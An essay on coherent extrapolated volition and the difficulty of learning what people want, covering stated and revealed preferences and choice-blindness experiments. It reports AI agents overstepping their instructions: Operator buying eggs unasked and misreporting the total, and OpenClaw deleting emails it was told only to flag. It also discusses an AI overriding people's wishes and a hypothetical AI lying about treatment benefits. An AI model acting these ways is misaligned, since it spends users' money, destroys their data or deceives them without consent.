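# Coherent extrapolated volition and the limits of asking people what they want

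## What people want, what they say and what a listener hears

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI safety, about what a very capable artificial intelligence should aim at. The AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. The proposal addresses the common problem that people often cannot say what they want, and listeners can misunderstand what they do say. But nobody can observe what a person would want after long reflection. Any estimate has to start from what people say and do now, and its accuracy depends heavily on how good that evidence is.

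### A dozen eggs

Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler gives a small example in *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses a web browser on its user's behalf, to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it his address. Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order, then switched to Instacart and bought a carton for $13.19. With the tip, delivery and other fees, the bill came to $31.43. Fowler learned of the purchase from his credit card app.

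Fowler wanted information about prices, and he typed the sentence above. Judging by what it did, Operator concluded that it should buy eggs. (For software, a "conclusion" need only mean the reading that fits its action.) An *articulation error* is a gap between what a person wants and the words they produce, and an *interpretation error* is a gap between what those words conveyed and what the listener concluded.

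Fowler's request was ambiguous, since "cheapest" could mean the price of the carton or the total including delivery. He also did not say that he wanted to approve any purchase. But most people would take "find" to mean "look for", so Operator's interpretation was probably more at fault than his wording. Operator also made mistakes that came from neither his wording nor its interpretation of it. It misreported the checkout total as $19.68, and OpenAI told Fowler that it should have asked for confirmation before buying anything.

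Other cases separate the two errors better. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington, D.C., and gets an itinerary with an extremely long layover. This is an articulation error, because the agent followed the instruction exactly and the traveller never thought to rule the layover out. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great* gives an example of an interpretation error. A parent let an agent collect replies to her son's birthday invitation, and by her account it looked for exact keywords and didn't count a reply such as "Oh great, see you there" as a yes.

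A listener can also lose an instruction. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails it would delete or archive and to do nothing until she said so. It then trashed and archived hundreds of them, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*. Yue said her large inbox had triggered compaction, in which the software condenses its record of the conversation to save space, and that this had removed her instruction. Clearer wording would hardly have helped, and neither would a clarifying question, since the agent could have lost the answer in the same way.

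### Why people misreport

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, whether or not anyone asked. A *misreport* is a stated preference that differs from the person's actual one. Misreports have several causes, and better questions address only some of them.

Questions work best when people already know what they want but have said only part of it. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, describes a test that Visa, the payments company, ran on 22 shopping agents. Each made 15 shopping trips for a television, a laptop or a hair appliance. The shoppers were simulated. A television shopper had a list of needs, such as compatibility with a child's games console, a 30-day return window and the Dolby Vision picture format, but volunteered only part of it, and the agent had to draw out the rest in a reasonable time. About 57% of the trips ended in a suitable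 purchase, and the two best agents reached 82%. These figures mix failures to ask with failures to search, so they don't show how much asking better questions would help on its own. The test is also limited because real shoppers often have no such list of needs.

Sometimes people know what they want but lack the words for it. "I know what I want, but I don't have the right adjectives," said one participant in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of how people correct chat assistants. Participants in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), a study of people trying out AI agents, also struggled to convey what they wanted, because they had many interconnected preferences in mind and did not know how much to pass on. A good question can help a lot, because it is easier to recognise what you want than to describe it. For example, the listener can show someone two designs side by side and ask which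 is closer to what they want.

People also *answer a different question* from the one the listener meant. Suppose Operator had asked Fowler whether $13.19 was all right, and he had thought that was the full delivered price. He might have sincerely said yes and still received a bill for $31.43. This is the easiest cause to fix, because the listener only has to state the total.

Finding out what someone wants is harder when they do not know it themselves. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, note that people may lack adequate conscious access to their own preferences. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, give the example of someone who asks for advice on being more productive without realising that they are burnt out. This person can honestly answer any number of questions about productivity without revealing the burnout.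 A question about workload might reveal it, but the listener has to suspect the problem first.

Or the person may have *no settled preference yet*. Jo and colleagues argue in a position paper that this is common. People tend to start a task with an abstract idea and make it concrete as they go, so someone who asks an AI system to draft an essay may not have decided what the essay should argue. In their view, clarifying questions rest on the wrong assumption that the user has a fixed objective for the system to recover. A question can still help such a person decide, but the answer is then a *constructed preference*, formed while answering and possibly shaped by the question's wording. Jo and colleagues warn that early drafts have a similar effect, because users find it hard to move away from them. Constructed preferences can still be useful evidence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024)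 argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so a preference carries information about those even if it is not itself the thing to aim for.

The remaining two causes depend more on who is asking than on the question. People *want to please*, or at least to look good. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), drawing on older work in economics and marketing, describes stated preferences as leaning towards ideals, intentions and socially desirable answers. For example, a dinner guest who dislikes the soup will usually praise it. Neutral wording helps a little and anonymity probably helps more. People may also *gain by lying*. A tenant whose landlord asks the most they could pay in rent has a reason to name a low figure, and removing that reason would require changing what the tenant stands to gain, not just rewording the question.

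### Which want to serve

Suppose now that nobody misspeaks and nobody mishears. There is still a choice to make, because "what the person wants" can mean several things. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, lists six things that an AI system might follow. They come apart if we imagine a man who tells a shopping agent to buy "the cheapest coffee" every week:

- **Instructions.** The agent does what he literally says. It buys a jar of instant coffee, which is no use in his machine.
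- **Expressed intentions.** The agent does what he means, and buys the cheapest ground coffee that the machine will take.
- **Revealed preferences.** The agent does what his behaviour suggests he prefers. His past orders are for a dark roast at twice the price, in quantities that come to five cups a day.
- **Informed preferences.** The agent does what he would want if he were rational and informed. He does not know that the late cups are keeping him awake. If he did, he would switch to decaffeinated coffee after lunch and keep his morning cup.
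- **Interests.** The agent does what is objectively best for him. Say that he has a heart condition and ought to give up caffeine entirely. He would refuse even with all the facts in front of him, but on this view the agent buys only decaffeinated coffee.
- **Values.** The agent does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines that. It might avoid a supplier that uses forced labour, whatever the man thinks about it.

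If someone asks, the man may say he would like to get down to one cup a day. This stated preference matches neither his orders nor his instruction. Gabriel does not list stated preferences separately, and he observes that the most developed accounts of alignment with preferences rely on behaviour rather than expressed opinion.

Each option has problems. Following instructions literally can produce results the person didn't want, as with King Midas's golden touch. Intentions can rest on false beliefs. Behaviour reflects addiction, short-sightedness and what people have resigned themselves to. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that those who have had few opportunities may come to want less. Informed preferences avoid many of these errors, but nobody observes them directly, so the designer has to filter the preferences people actually show and decide what to remove. A well-informed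 person can also still want to harm themselves or somebody else. Interests leave open how to weigh one person's good against another's. Gabriel himself favours principles anchored in values, which raises the question of who chooses those principles.

CEV sits closest to informed preferences, stretched from one person to the whole of humanity. It therefore inherits the trouble with the filter.

### Asking and watching

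*Value learning* means having an AI system use evidence to infer what people want, instead of giving it a fixed goal. Much of the technical work has used behaviour as evidence. In inverse reinforcement learning, the system observes what someone does and looks for a reward function (a numerical score over outcomes) that would make the behaviour sensible. In other versions, the person knows about the learner and tries to help it, for instance by giving demonstrations or saying which of two outcomes is better.

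The main reason to ask people what they want, rather than only watch what they do, is that asking covers more situations. As Gabriel points out, behaviour is informative only about choices that people meet in real life. Emergencies are rare, so there is little behaviour to learn from, though they may be where a mistake matters most. There is also little to learn from when something does not exist yet. A person can say today whether they would want to be kept alive on a ventilator, or what they would think of a city without cars, but no record of their purchases contains the answer. Asking is also quicker. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of two friends looking for a time to meet, who do better to compare calendars than to guess separately from each other's habits.

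The opposing argument is that actions are better evidence of what people want than statements, because acting requires giving something up. Someone who says that eggs are worth thirty dollars gives up nothing, unlike someone who pays thirty dollars for them. Dafoe and colleagues describe a costly signal as an action that reveals information because it is too hard to fake, such as earning a good grade in a difficult course. When speakers give up nothing by talking and their interests conflict with the listener's, the listener may ignore them.

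Economics has a stronger version of this view. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices and treats a preference ordering as only a formal description of them. On this theory, people have no preferences separate from their choices that their words could describe, correctly or incorrectly. This position seems hard for the designer of an AI system to hold, because the system will have to act in situations where its user has never chosen anything.

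The argument from cost also covers less behaviour than it might appear to, since a click takes about as little effort as a word. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) notes that someone's click on a link may neither benefit them nor reflect their values. Records of behaviour can be wrong too. Fowler's Instacart history presumably now lists a dozen eggs for $31.43 as his purchase, although he didn't approve it.

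Ellis and Huang compared how well people's past choices and their written instructions predict what they will choose next. The 267 people in their analysis chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them in similar problems. Each person then made 13 new choices. An agent built on the language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of these from the person's earlier choices alone, and 71% from the written instructions alone. Two earlier choices from suitable problems were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions. More informative instructions were possible, but people mostly did not write them, seemingly because they had trouble articulating their preferences. When the researchers had Claude write instructions from the same 13 earlier choices, an agent using them predicted 73% of the new ones.

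This is limited evidence against asking. The gap is three percentage points, and an agent with no information about the person scored 65%, so neither channel added much. For 28% of people, the instructions did better than the choices. The test also favours watching, since the researchers scored both agents on further choices much like the earlier ones. Instructions ought to be most useful when no past choice resembles the new case, which the experiment did not test. However, people could not tell which channel suited them. Excluding ties, 56% delegated their decisions to the agent that predicted them better, which is statistically no different from guessing, so a designer cannot safely leave the choice of channel to each user.

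### Words as evidence

A listener can treat what people say as evidence of what they want, rather than simply believing or ignoring it. The standard account of how to do this is *Bayesian updating*. The listener starts with some degree of belief in each thing the person might want. After hearing the person speak, the listener estimates how probable those words would be if the person wanted each of these things. This probability is called the *likelihood*. The listener then shifts belief towards the wants that made the words more probable and away from the others.

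In the egg example, someone who only wanted to know prices might well write "find the cheapest". Someone who wanted eggs delivered could write that too, but would be more likely to write "order" or "get me". The word "find" is therefore evidence of a request for information, but not conclusive evidence. Fowler also gave Operator his address and logged it in to grocery sites. This is only weak evidence that he wanted to buy, because someone who just wanted an accurate delivered price would have had to do the same.

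The likelihoods come from the listener's *human model*, which is their assumption about how a person's wants produce their words and choices. A listener with a bad human model can understand every word and still be wrong about what the person wants. For example, a listener who assumes that people always say what they think will be fooled by the dinner guest. If the listener knows that polite guests praise the soup whether or not they like it, they will learn almost nothing from the praise, because it was about equally probable either way. They learn more if the guest asks for a second bowl, since fewer people who disliked the soup would ask for more.

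## Fred and the two boxes in the 2004 proposal

Even a listener who understands a request exactly may not help by granting it, because the person asking may be wrong about the world. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts from such a case. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the person he asks knows that the diamond is in box B.

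Fred has made no articulation error, since box A is the box he has decided on, and the listener has heard him correctly. The mistake lies in the belief that led him from the want to the request. A helpful listener might tell Fred to ask for box B, let him look inside both boxes, hand him box B, move the diamond into box A, destroy box A with a flamethrower, or let him take the empty box and learn to be more careful. What the listener should not do is hand over box A and see no problem. Yudkowsky gives four ways of stating what the problem is:

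1. Fred would be disappointed with box A and happier with box B.
2. If Fred gets box A, he will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B. If he gets box B, he will be satisfied with his choice.
3. Fred wanted the box with the diamond in it, and chose box A only because he guessed that this was the one.
4. If Fred had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

All four tests favour box B, but they can disagree. If the listener slipped Fred a drug that made him delighted with an empty box, he would be happy with box A and never regret it. The first two tests would then no longer favour box B, but the last two still would. The CEV formula mostly extends the fourth. Yudkowsky uses *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and *decision* for his choice of box A.

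He then asks Fred a much harder question: what should the code of a Friendly AI look like? ("Friendly AI", or FAI, is his name for a powerful AI with a goal that is good for people.) Fred is now a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and no single fact would be enough to correct him. He would have to learn whole disciplines, answer moral questions that he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become more intelligent. This would take years, and the different people Fred could become would probably write different AIs. Today's Fred might not recognise any of those people as himself.

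Some of Fred's present wishes still bear on the question. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. No survey could get this answer from him, because he would not understand what he was being asked.

### The clauses of the formula

CEV extends the approach used for Fred to all of humanity. Yudkowsky states CEV "in poetic terms" as a series of clauses, then explains each one.

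The clause *if we knew more* covers the case of the boxes. *Thought faster*, which includes thinking better as well as more quickly, covers errors of reasoning. For example, someone plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought would prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.

The phrase *were more the people we wished we were* covers desires that people would rather not have. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to murder Steve. When someone asks him why, he says that Steve hurts other people and needs to be stopped. In fact, Fred simply hates Steve and has rationalised the rest. (People do misjudge their own motives, as the experiments in the next section show.) But Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified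 by his plan. So killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though he has decided to do it.

*Had grown up farther together* means that the model should include how people influence one another as they develop. Otherwise it would predict what each person would become "alone in a padded cell" and leave out the social pressures that make people kinder.

The next two clauses concern disagreement. *Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges* means the AI should keep options open when humanity's course depends on decisions people have not yet made. *Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere* means it should act on agreement. The strength and clarity of preferences count as well as the number of people who hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of people might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%.

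A later article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, uses animal protection as an example. A small group that cares strongly about animals should be able to protect them if most people gain little from hurting them. The article draws on philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which each party has limited influence and can spend more of it on what matters most to it. But in a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a criticism from Thomas Cederborg. In Bostrom's original version, the parties start bargaining from a position where each has a random chance of becoming dictator. If 1% of people truly wanted everyone else to suffer, and that suffering would be a hundred times as bad as a good future would be good, they could demand nearly everything in return for not causing it. Giving weight to strong feelings therefore also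 gives power to minorities who want to harm others.

The last two clauses apply the formula to itself. *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated* means that the AI checks whether Fred would want a given desire included before working out what his volition favours. *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted* allows the whole procedure to rewrite or replace itself. Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning a first procedure for finding out which procedure people would want, which might be something other than CEV, or no AI at all.

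### Spread, muddle and distance

The extrapolation may not give a clear answer even for one person. Yudkowsky defines three quantities to describe this, and calls them ad hoc.

*Spread* is unpredictability. If the best possible prediction is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, your volition about the banana is spread out. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when you would not want a banana if you got one but would complain that you wanted one if you didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain your volition to your present self, and how firm the steps leading to it were. Your actual decision is "ground zero". At short distance, you would readily agree once somebody explained your volition to you. At medium distance, you would need a long education and a lot of argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, you would find your own volition incomprehensible.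 Box B is a short-distance extrapolation for Fred, and sparing Steve is a medium-distance one.

Distance and spread weaken a "yes" much faster than a "no". Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying existing cheesecakes. He argues that steering humanity into one specific future takes more influence than ruling one out, so it should require more agreement and better predictions. A mistaken veto also presumably does less harm, since it often leaves people roughly where they were.

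Some vetoes would rule out many futures. Yudkowsky suggests that later generations might come to see sending children to school as a crime. A veto on schooling would change nearly everyone's life, and people today would find it as baffling as compulsory cheesecake. By his reasoning, a veto needs little agreement only when it rules out a narrow set of futures, so the AI would have to judge how much each veto rules out.

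When spread and muddle are too great, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, rather than guess. Yudkowsky was less settled on the rules about agreement and influence. Later in the essay, he demotes them to features of a pleasant place to live, and says the initial dynamic might or might not include them. He had come to worry that requiring compromise at the start would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design.

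### What becomes of a stated wish

Yudkowsky notes that nobody has a display on the back of their neck showing their volition, so the AI has to compute it. It would use knowledge about the person, which might include a complete readout of their brain or an approximate model of their mind, and facts about the world, such as where the diamond is. Ideally, the result would match what one would find by adding knowledge to Fred's mind, having him think for a year, or letting him grow up for another fifty years. Fred's present decision to ask for box A counts for something in this calculation, but it has no special standing and can be outweighed if his future self would be horrified by it.

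Yudkowsky's mailing-list post *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing* (2004) explains that the question is what extrapolated humankind would *decide*, which is broader than what it would want. The AI therefore does not list Fred's wants and satisfy them. People do not act as if they were maximising a fixed score, so there may be no such score to copy. And an AI whose goal was to satisfy human wants could alter people to make their wants easy to satisfy, much as the drug makes Fred happy with an empty box.

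The proposal relies on people's judgments but also tries to correct them. One questioner worried that CEV would put inalienable rights to a majority vote. Yudkowsky answered that the AI "has to ask you" what those rights are, because your sense that something is an inalienable right "isn't recorded anywhere else an FAI can find it". Yet Fred's answers about the boxes and about Steve are both misleading, and Yudkowsky does not trust his own answers either. He says that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

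"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" proposes correcting people by their own standards. The AI can start by asking what Fred would mean by "wisdom" if he knew more and thought faster, because it needs a definition of "wiser" before it can ask what a wiser Fred would say. It can then ask what that wiser Fred would mean by the word, keeping track of the growing distance from the actual Fred. The AI puts these questions to a model of Fred's mind and need not ask Fred himself.

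How well this works depends on the model, and Yudkowsky says his essay describes what he wants, not how to build it. He allows that very crude modelling from a tiny amount of information might predict some of what humanity wants. That seems plausible in the paperclip case, since almost any evidence about Fred would show that he does not want to die. It seems much less plausible in Steve's case, where Fred's words are misleading and the AI corrects for this by inspecting Fred's mind. Without a brain readout, the AI would have to rely on what Fred says and does, and a later section covers a proof that behaviour alone does not determine what someone wants.

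### Orange juice, pizza and the first AI

Arbital gives an everyday version of Fred's boxes. A friend asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you expect your friend would ask for it if they could see what you see. In a variant, there is orange juice, but it is poisoned and your friend doesn't know. Most people would call acting on these guesses helping, not extrapolation. But both are very short-distance extrapolations, and a friend who dislikes lemonade can refuse it.

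Another example is a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking fits these choices, so better questions could not uncover one. Arbital suggests several ways to help this person anyway:

- Give them whichever topping they would pick with all three on offer.
- Work out from their brain chemistry which one they would enjoy most.
- Let them choose for themselves, and just make sure that the pizza isn't poisoned.
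- Predict what they would ask for after learning that their preferences run in a circle.

If the last answer varies wildly with how you explain the circle, the advice is to go back to one of the other answers. It would not help to refuse to deal with the person, to serve your own favourite topping, or to give pepperoni to a vegetarian because they would like the taste.

An answer that depends on the explanation is a constructed preference, and here the extrapolation constructed it. This hardly matters for pizza, since any of the three toppings would do. It matters more for a question like whether to give up eating animals, where the fallback options would not settle what the person ought to do.

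Arbital also says that nobody should try CEV with their first advanced AI. CEV would give the AI an open-ended mission to pursue on its own, which is harder to make safe than a limited task. The goal also refers back to itself, and phrases such as "know more" are complicated and depend on values. The builders would probably first need an AI that understood what they meant by their instructions, which they would then tell to carry out CEV. That AI would have to learn what people mean, because nobody could write it all down. The article therefore recommends first building an AI for a limited task that removes the immediate danger, and keeping CEV as a goal that people can agree on in advance for a second AI. On this plan, CEV cannot replace the work of understanding ordinary requests, because an AI that misinterprets the request to carry out CEV will extrapolate everyone in the wrong way.

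### Whether there is one way to idealise a person

Wei Dai, who has written about CEV and value learning for many years, argues that someone with different life experiences would end up as a different person with different values. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, makes the related point that there is no canonical way to scale a human up. If Fred's teachers start him on economics, he may then hear moral philosophy as an economist would. Starting with moral philosophy might produce a different Fred. Neither order is correct, and each Fred might be quite satisfied with how he turned out.

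In 2004, Yudkowsky already expected that different Freds would write different AIs, and that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different stable results. He considered this acceptable as long as people ended up somewhere good to live, and he thought the AI should act only where the extrapolations agreed. Other defenders add that many different futures would be far better than the present, so even a random choice among sensible procedures would turn out well.

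This reply works well for disasters, since nearly every version of Fred would refuse the paperclips. But it means CEV could settle fewer other questions, because the more the extrapolations depend on their starting point, the less they agree. Nobody knows how much agreement would remain. Arbital argues that if a method found no agreement even on avoiding the paperclips, its designers should suspect the method. That is reasonable, but a designer who keeps discarding methods is choosing the answer. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Arbital warns that after a dozen, the version that passed would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

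Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* doubts that what an idealised version of you would value can serve as a privileged standard for what you should value. In his view, people can make mistakes about how to get what they already value, and they can choose how much authority to give to various hypothetical selves. Fred's choice of box is a mistake about how to get what he already values, so Carlsmith's argument doesn't affect that example. It does affect the AI code example, because the educated Fred's answer can count as correcting today's Fred only if somebody first decides to treat the educated Fred as an authority.

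The philosopher David Sobel has criticised ideal-adviser theories, which hold that what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would advise. A reader's comment beneath Arbital's article describes one of his objections, that the perfected adviser might find the ordinary person's life so inferior and hopeless by comparison that it would recommend death. The reader suggests giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see a misinformed person who could improve, and would have no reason to recommend death to anyone not already suicidal.

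This restriction probably helps, since it keeps the adviser close to the person it advises. It does not guarantee sympathy, because people who have escaped a hard life sometimes look down on those still living it. CEV partly guards against such contempt by treating distant positive advice with suspicion. But an adviser could express the same contempt as a veto on continuing as before, and CEV gives vetoes more weight.

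### When the system overrides what people say

Yudkowsky does not want people to treat each other the way CEV would treat them. He writes that a helpful human should not extrapolate a friend's volition past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are too unreliable at extrapolating and have too strong an evolved tendency to interfere in other people's lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's view should stand, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to serve Fred's volition despite his protests. He mentions parents and children as a dangerous exception that society accepts.

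But Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that a powerful system should simply obey. He imagines giving Fred a genie that tries to explain why a wish is dangerous, but grants it anyway when Fred angrily tells it to stop arguing. If the wish killed Fred, Yudkowsky would see little moral difference between the genie and a bullet. "Genies ain't human, humans ain't genies," he writes, and the two need different precautions.

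The objection is that this invites paternalism. If an AI may set aside what Fred says because a better-informed Fred would say something else, Fred can no longer prove it wrong by protesting. Yudkowsky answers that CEV has no moral authority, and that he would feel no obligation to change his own opinions to match it. He also hopes it would choose a few background rules that people could understand, without managing their lives, and would give way to direct voting as they became wise enough. Neither answer gives Fred a way to stop it in the meantime. The questioner who raised inalienable rights objected that the power to coerce individuals did not sound right. Yudkowsky replied that he saw no way to rule it out in advance without taking over the world himself.

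Yudkowsky instead offers a possible *Last Judge*, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before anyone sets the AI irrevocably in motion. Until then, the programmers may also switch the system off, but they may not adjust its results to suit themselves. Yudkowsky is not sure that a Last Judge would be necessary, and he recognizes that the job would be hard. An American from 1800 would have been horrified by much of the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. A good future will shock us too, so a Judge who rejects everything shocking will reject good futures.

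Arbital describes the same dilemma with ancient Greeks who build a CEV system. If they look at the result, they may reject it because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips. The article suggests letting one volunteer look, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the volunteer rejects the result, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust the outcome.

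The Last Judge's answer is a stated preference from a present-day person who has not learned more, thought longer or grown wiser, and who may misunderstand what they are looking at. A system meant to correct people's mistaken answers would depend on an uncorrected answer at its final step. Yudkowsky admits that if he wrote down ten questions a Last Judge might face, he would not answer all ten correctly.

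Arbital describes another check in case most people turn out to be selfish even after extrapolation. The extrapolated volition of everyone who contributed to the project would vote for or against running humanity's CEV. If it voted against, the AI would extrapolate humanity's volition again, leaving out the parts of people that would disregard others if they had the power. The contributors' extrapolated volition would then vote on that version, and a second rejection would shut the system down. People as they are now would not have to judge the outcome. But the outcome and the check would both depend on the same method of extrapolation, so a flaw in it could corrupt both.

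### Keeping the ideal without the extrapolation

Two papers from 2026 argue, as Yudkowsky did, that an AI should aim at something better than people's immediate wishes, but they do not extrapolate those wishes to an endpoint. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. An AI that meets them can then adapt to the different values people hold. They argue that almost any goal depends on these four things, so designers can adopt them without working out what humanity ultimately wants. Designers can also test for accuracy and competence today, but nobody can test the output of CEV.

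Kazeev and Phan disagree with CEV mainly about deception. People often overestimate their own abilities and prospects, and these illusions help them persevere. An AI that optimised only for results might find that overstating a treatment's benefits makes patients more likely to take it. If idealised humanity approved of such lies, an AI following CEV would tell them. Kazeev and Phan instead forbid the AI to sacrifice honesty for a better outcome. It may choose its emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor would, but not make things up. This protects Fred against one kind of paternalism, because he can at least believe what the system tells him.

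The floor still rests partly on what people say they want. Kazeev and Phan observe that people say they want accurate and honest AI but give agreeable answers higher ratings. They treat what people say as the better guide to what they aspire to, whereas economists usually treat behaviour as the better evidence. Trusting what people say may well be right for honesty, but somebody has to decide when to do so. Kazeev and Phan also accept that users would abandon an assistant that was too strict, so they would not enforce the standard absolutely for now.

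In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They name CEV as a precursor but do not assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Individuals and communities would decide for themselves what a system should pursue. One person might choose an assistant that follows instructions, and another might choose one that helps them keep to their long-term goals. They call the second "consented guidance" and contrast it with a system whose makers define or enforce those goals on the user's behalf.

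This answers the charge of paternalism better than the Last Judge does, because each person gives permission for their own case. It also relies heavily on the wording of that permission. Someone might ask an assistant in January to help them stop gambling, then tell it in March to place a bet. Both instructions are sincere, and the assistant has to judge whether the second breaks the January resolution or withdraws it.

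## Experiments in which people misdescribe their own choices

If a gambler gives an assistant two conflicting instructions, the assistant could ask for the reasons behind each. Knowing someone's reasons would also help a listener work out what that person wants in a situation neither foresaw. But people can sincerely give the wrong reasons, as Fred does when he explains why Steve has to be stopped. Psychologists have tested people's accounts of their choices mainly in experiments where the experimenter knows something about the choice that the chooser does not.

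### Switched photographs

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) used a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For each pair, the experimenter held up both photographs and the participant pointed to one. The experimenter then laid both face down and slid the chosen one across the table for the participant to pick up. For six of the pairs, he also asked why the participant had chosen that face.

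In three of those six cases, the participant picked up the photograph they had not chosen. The experimenter had hidden a copy of it behind the one the participant pointed to. He slid the hidden card across and covered the original with his sleeve, and the participant saw neither face for about two seconds. Someone who had pointed to a blonde woman might then explain the choice while looking at a dark-haired one.

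Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches (13%) when they happened. The researchers varied how long people had to choose and how similar the two faces were. People noticed somewhat more switches when they had unlimited time, but no more than 27% even when the faces were also dissimilar. Similarity made no difference overall. Participants detected at most 26% of all switches, including those they identified in an interview afterwards. When the researchers described an experiment of this kind to the people who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would have spotted the switch.

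Johansson and colleagues call this *choice blindness*. People's explanations for the wrong face were about as long, detailed and confident as those for faces they had chosen. Some mentioned features that only the wrong face had, which cannot have produced the choice. For example, someone who chose the blonde woman might say they liked dark hair. Other explanations fitted only the original face, such as praising a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so some memory of the first choice could survive. Many, such as "she has a nice face", could apply to either.

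The researchers suggest that people may also routinely invent reasons for choices nobody has tampered with. The similarity between explanations for swapped and unswapped photographs is only weak evidence for this, because someone holding the photograph they chose may correctly describe what they like about the face and still sound like someone who is making up a reason. The experiment can reveal an invented reason only when the photograph has been swapped.

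Inattention is probably part of the explanation, but in an earlier version on a computer, eye-tracking showed that participants looked at the faces before and after choosing. They still caught only 37% of the switches. The researchers have no doubt that most people would have caught the switches if they had been asked to look for them. People rarely check whether they have received the thing they pointed at, because they almost always have. The Lund researchers later repeated the trick with jams and teas, and tasters caught no more than a third of the switches.

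### Switched opinions

People might keep better track of opinions they care about than of which of two strangers they found better looking. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated abstract principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism.

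Some of the statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page on the clipboard. When participants folded that page over the back of the board, the slip stuck there and exposed the opposite statements underneath, next to the same ratings. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to strongly agree that it should be permitted to. The experimenter asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which the slip had reversed.

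Participants corrected 47% of the reversals, mostly by saying that they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. But 69% of participants accepted at least one reversal. Independent raters, who did not know the original answers, judged that 53% of participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even where participants had given the most extreme rating, they missed nearly a third of the reversals.

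Participants were still much better at noticing changes to their opinions than to their choices of faces, and the stronger their original answer, the more likely they were to correct the reversal. Accepting a reversal is partly reasonable, because the form had the participant's own marks on it and most people would trust a form they had just filled in over their memory of it. The experimenter's summary, which began "so you do agree that", may also have influenced some people, and language models that question their users raise the same problem. But someone who heard only the explanation would often have concluded that the participant held the opposite of the view they had given a few minutes before.

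Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, describe an experiment run during the 2010 Swedish general election. While each participant rated 12 policies, the experimenter secretly filled in a second sheet that favoured the rival coalition, then stuck it over the first. The 113 people given altered sheets corrected 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of these people accepted a total score that put them in the opposite camp. Their voting intentions then moved towards the false score by an average of 15.9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre line, compared with 1.7 millimetres for a group of 47 people who saw their real answers.

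The researchers conclude that 48% of the treated group were willing to consider changing sides. This figure is generous because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after. Ten percent of the group switched from one coalition to the other, and another 19% went from supporting a coalition to being undecided.

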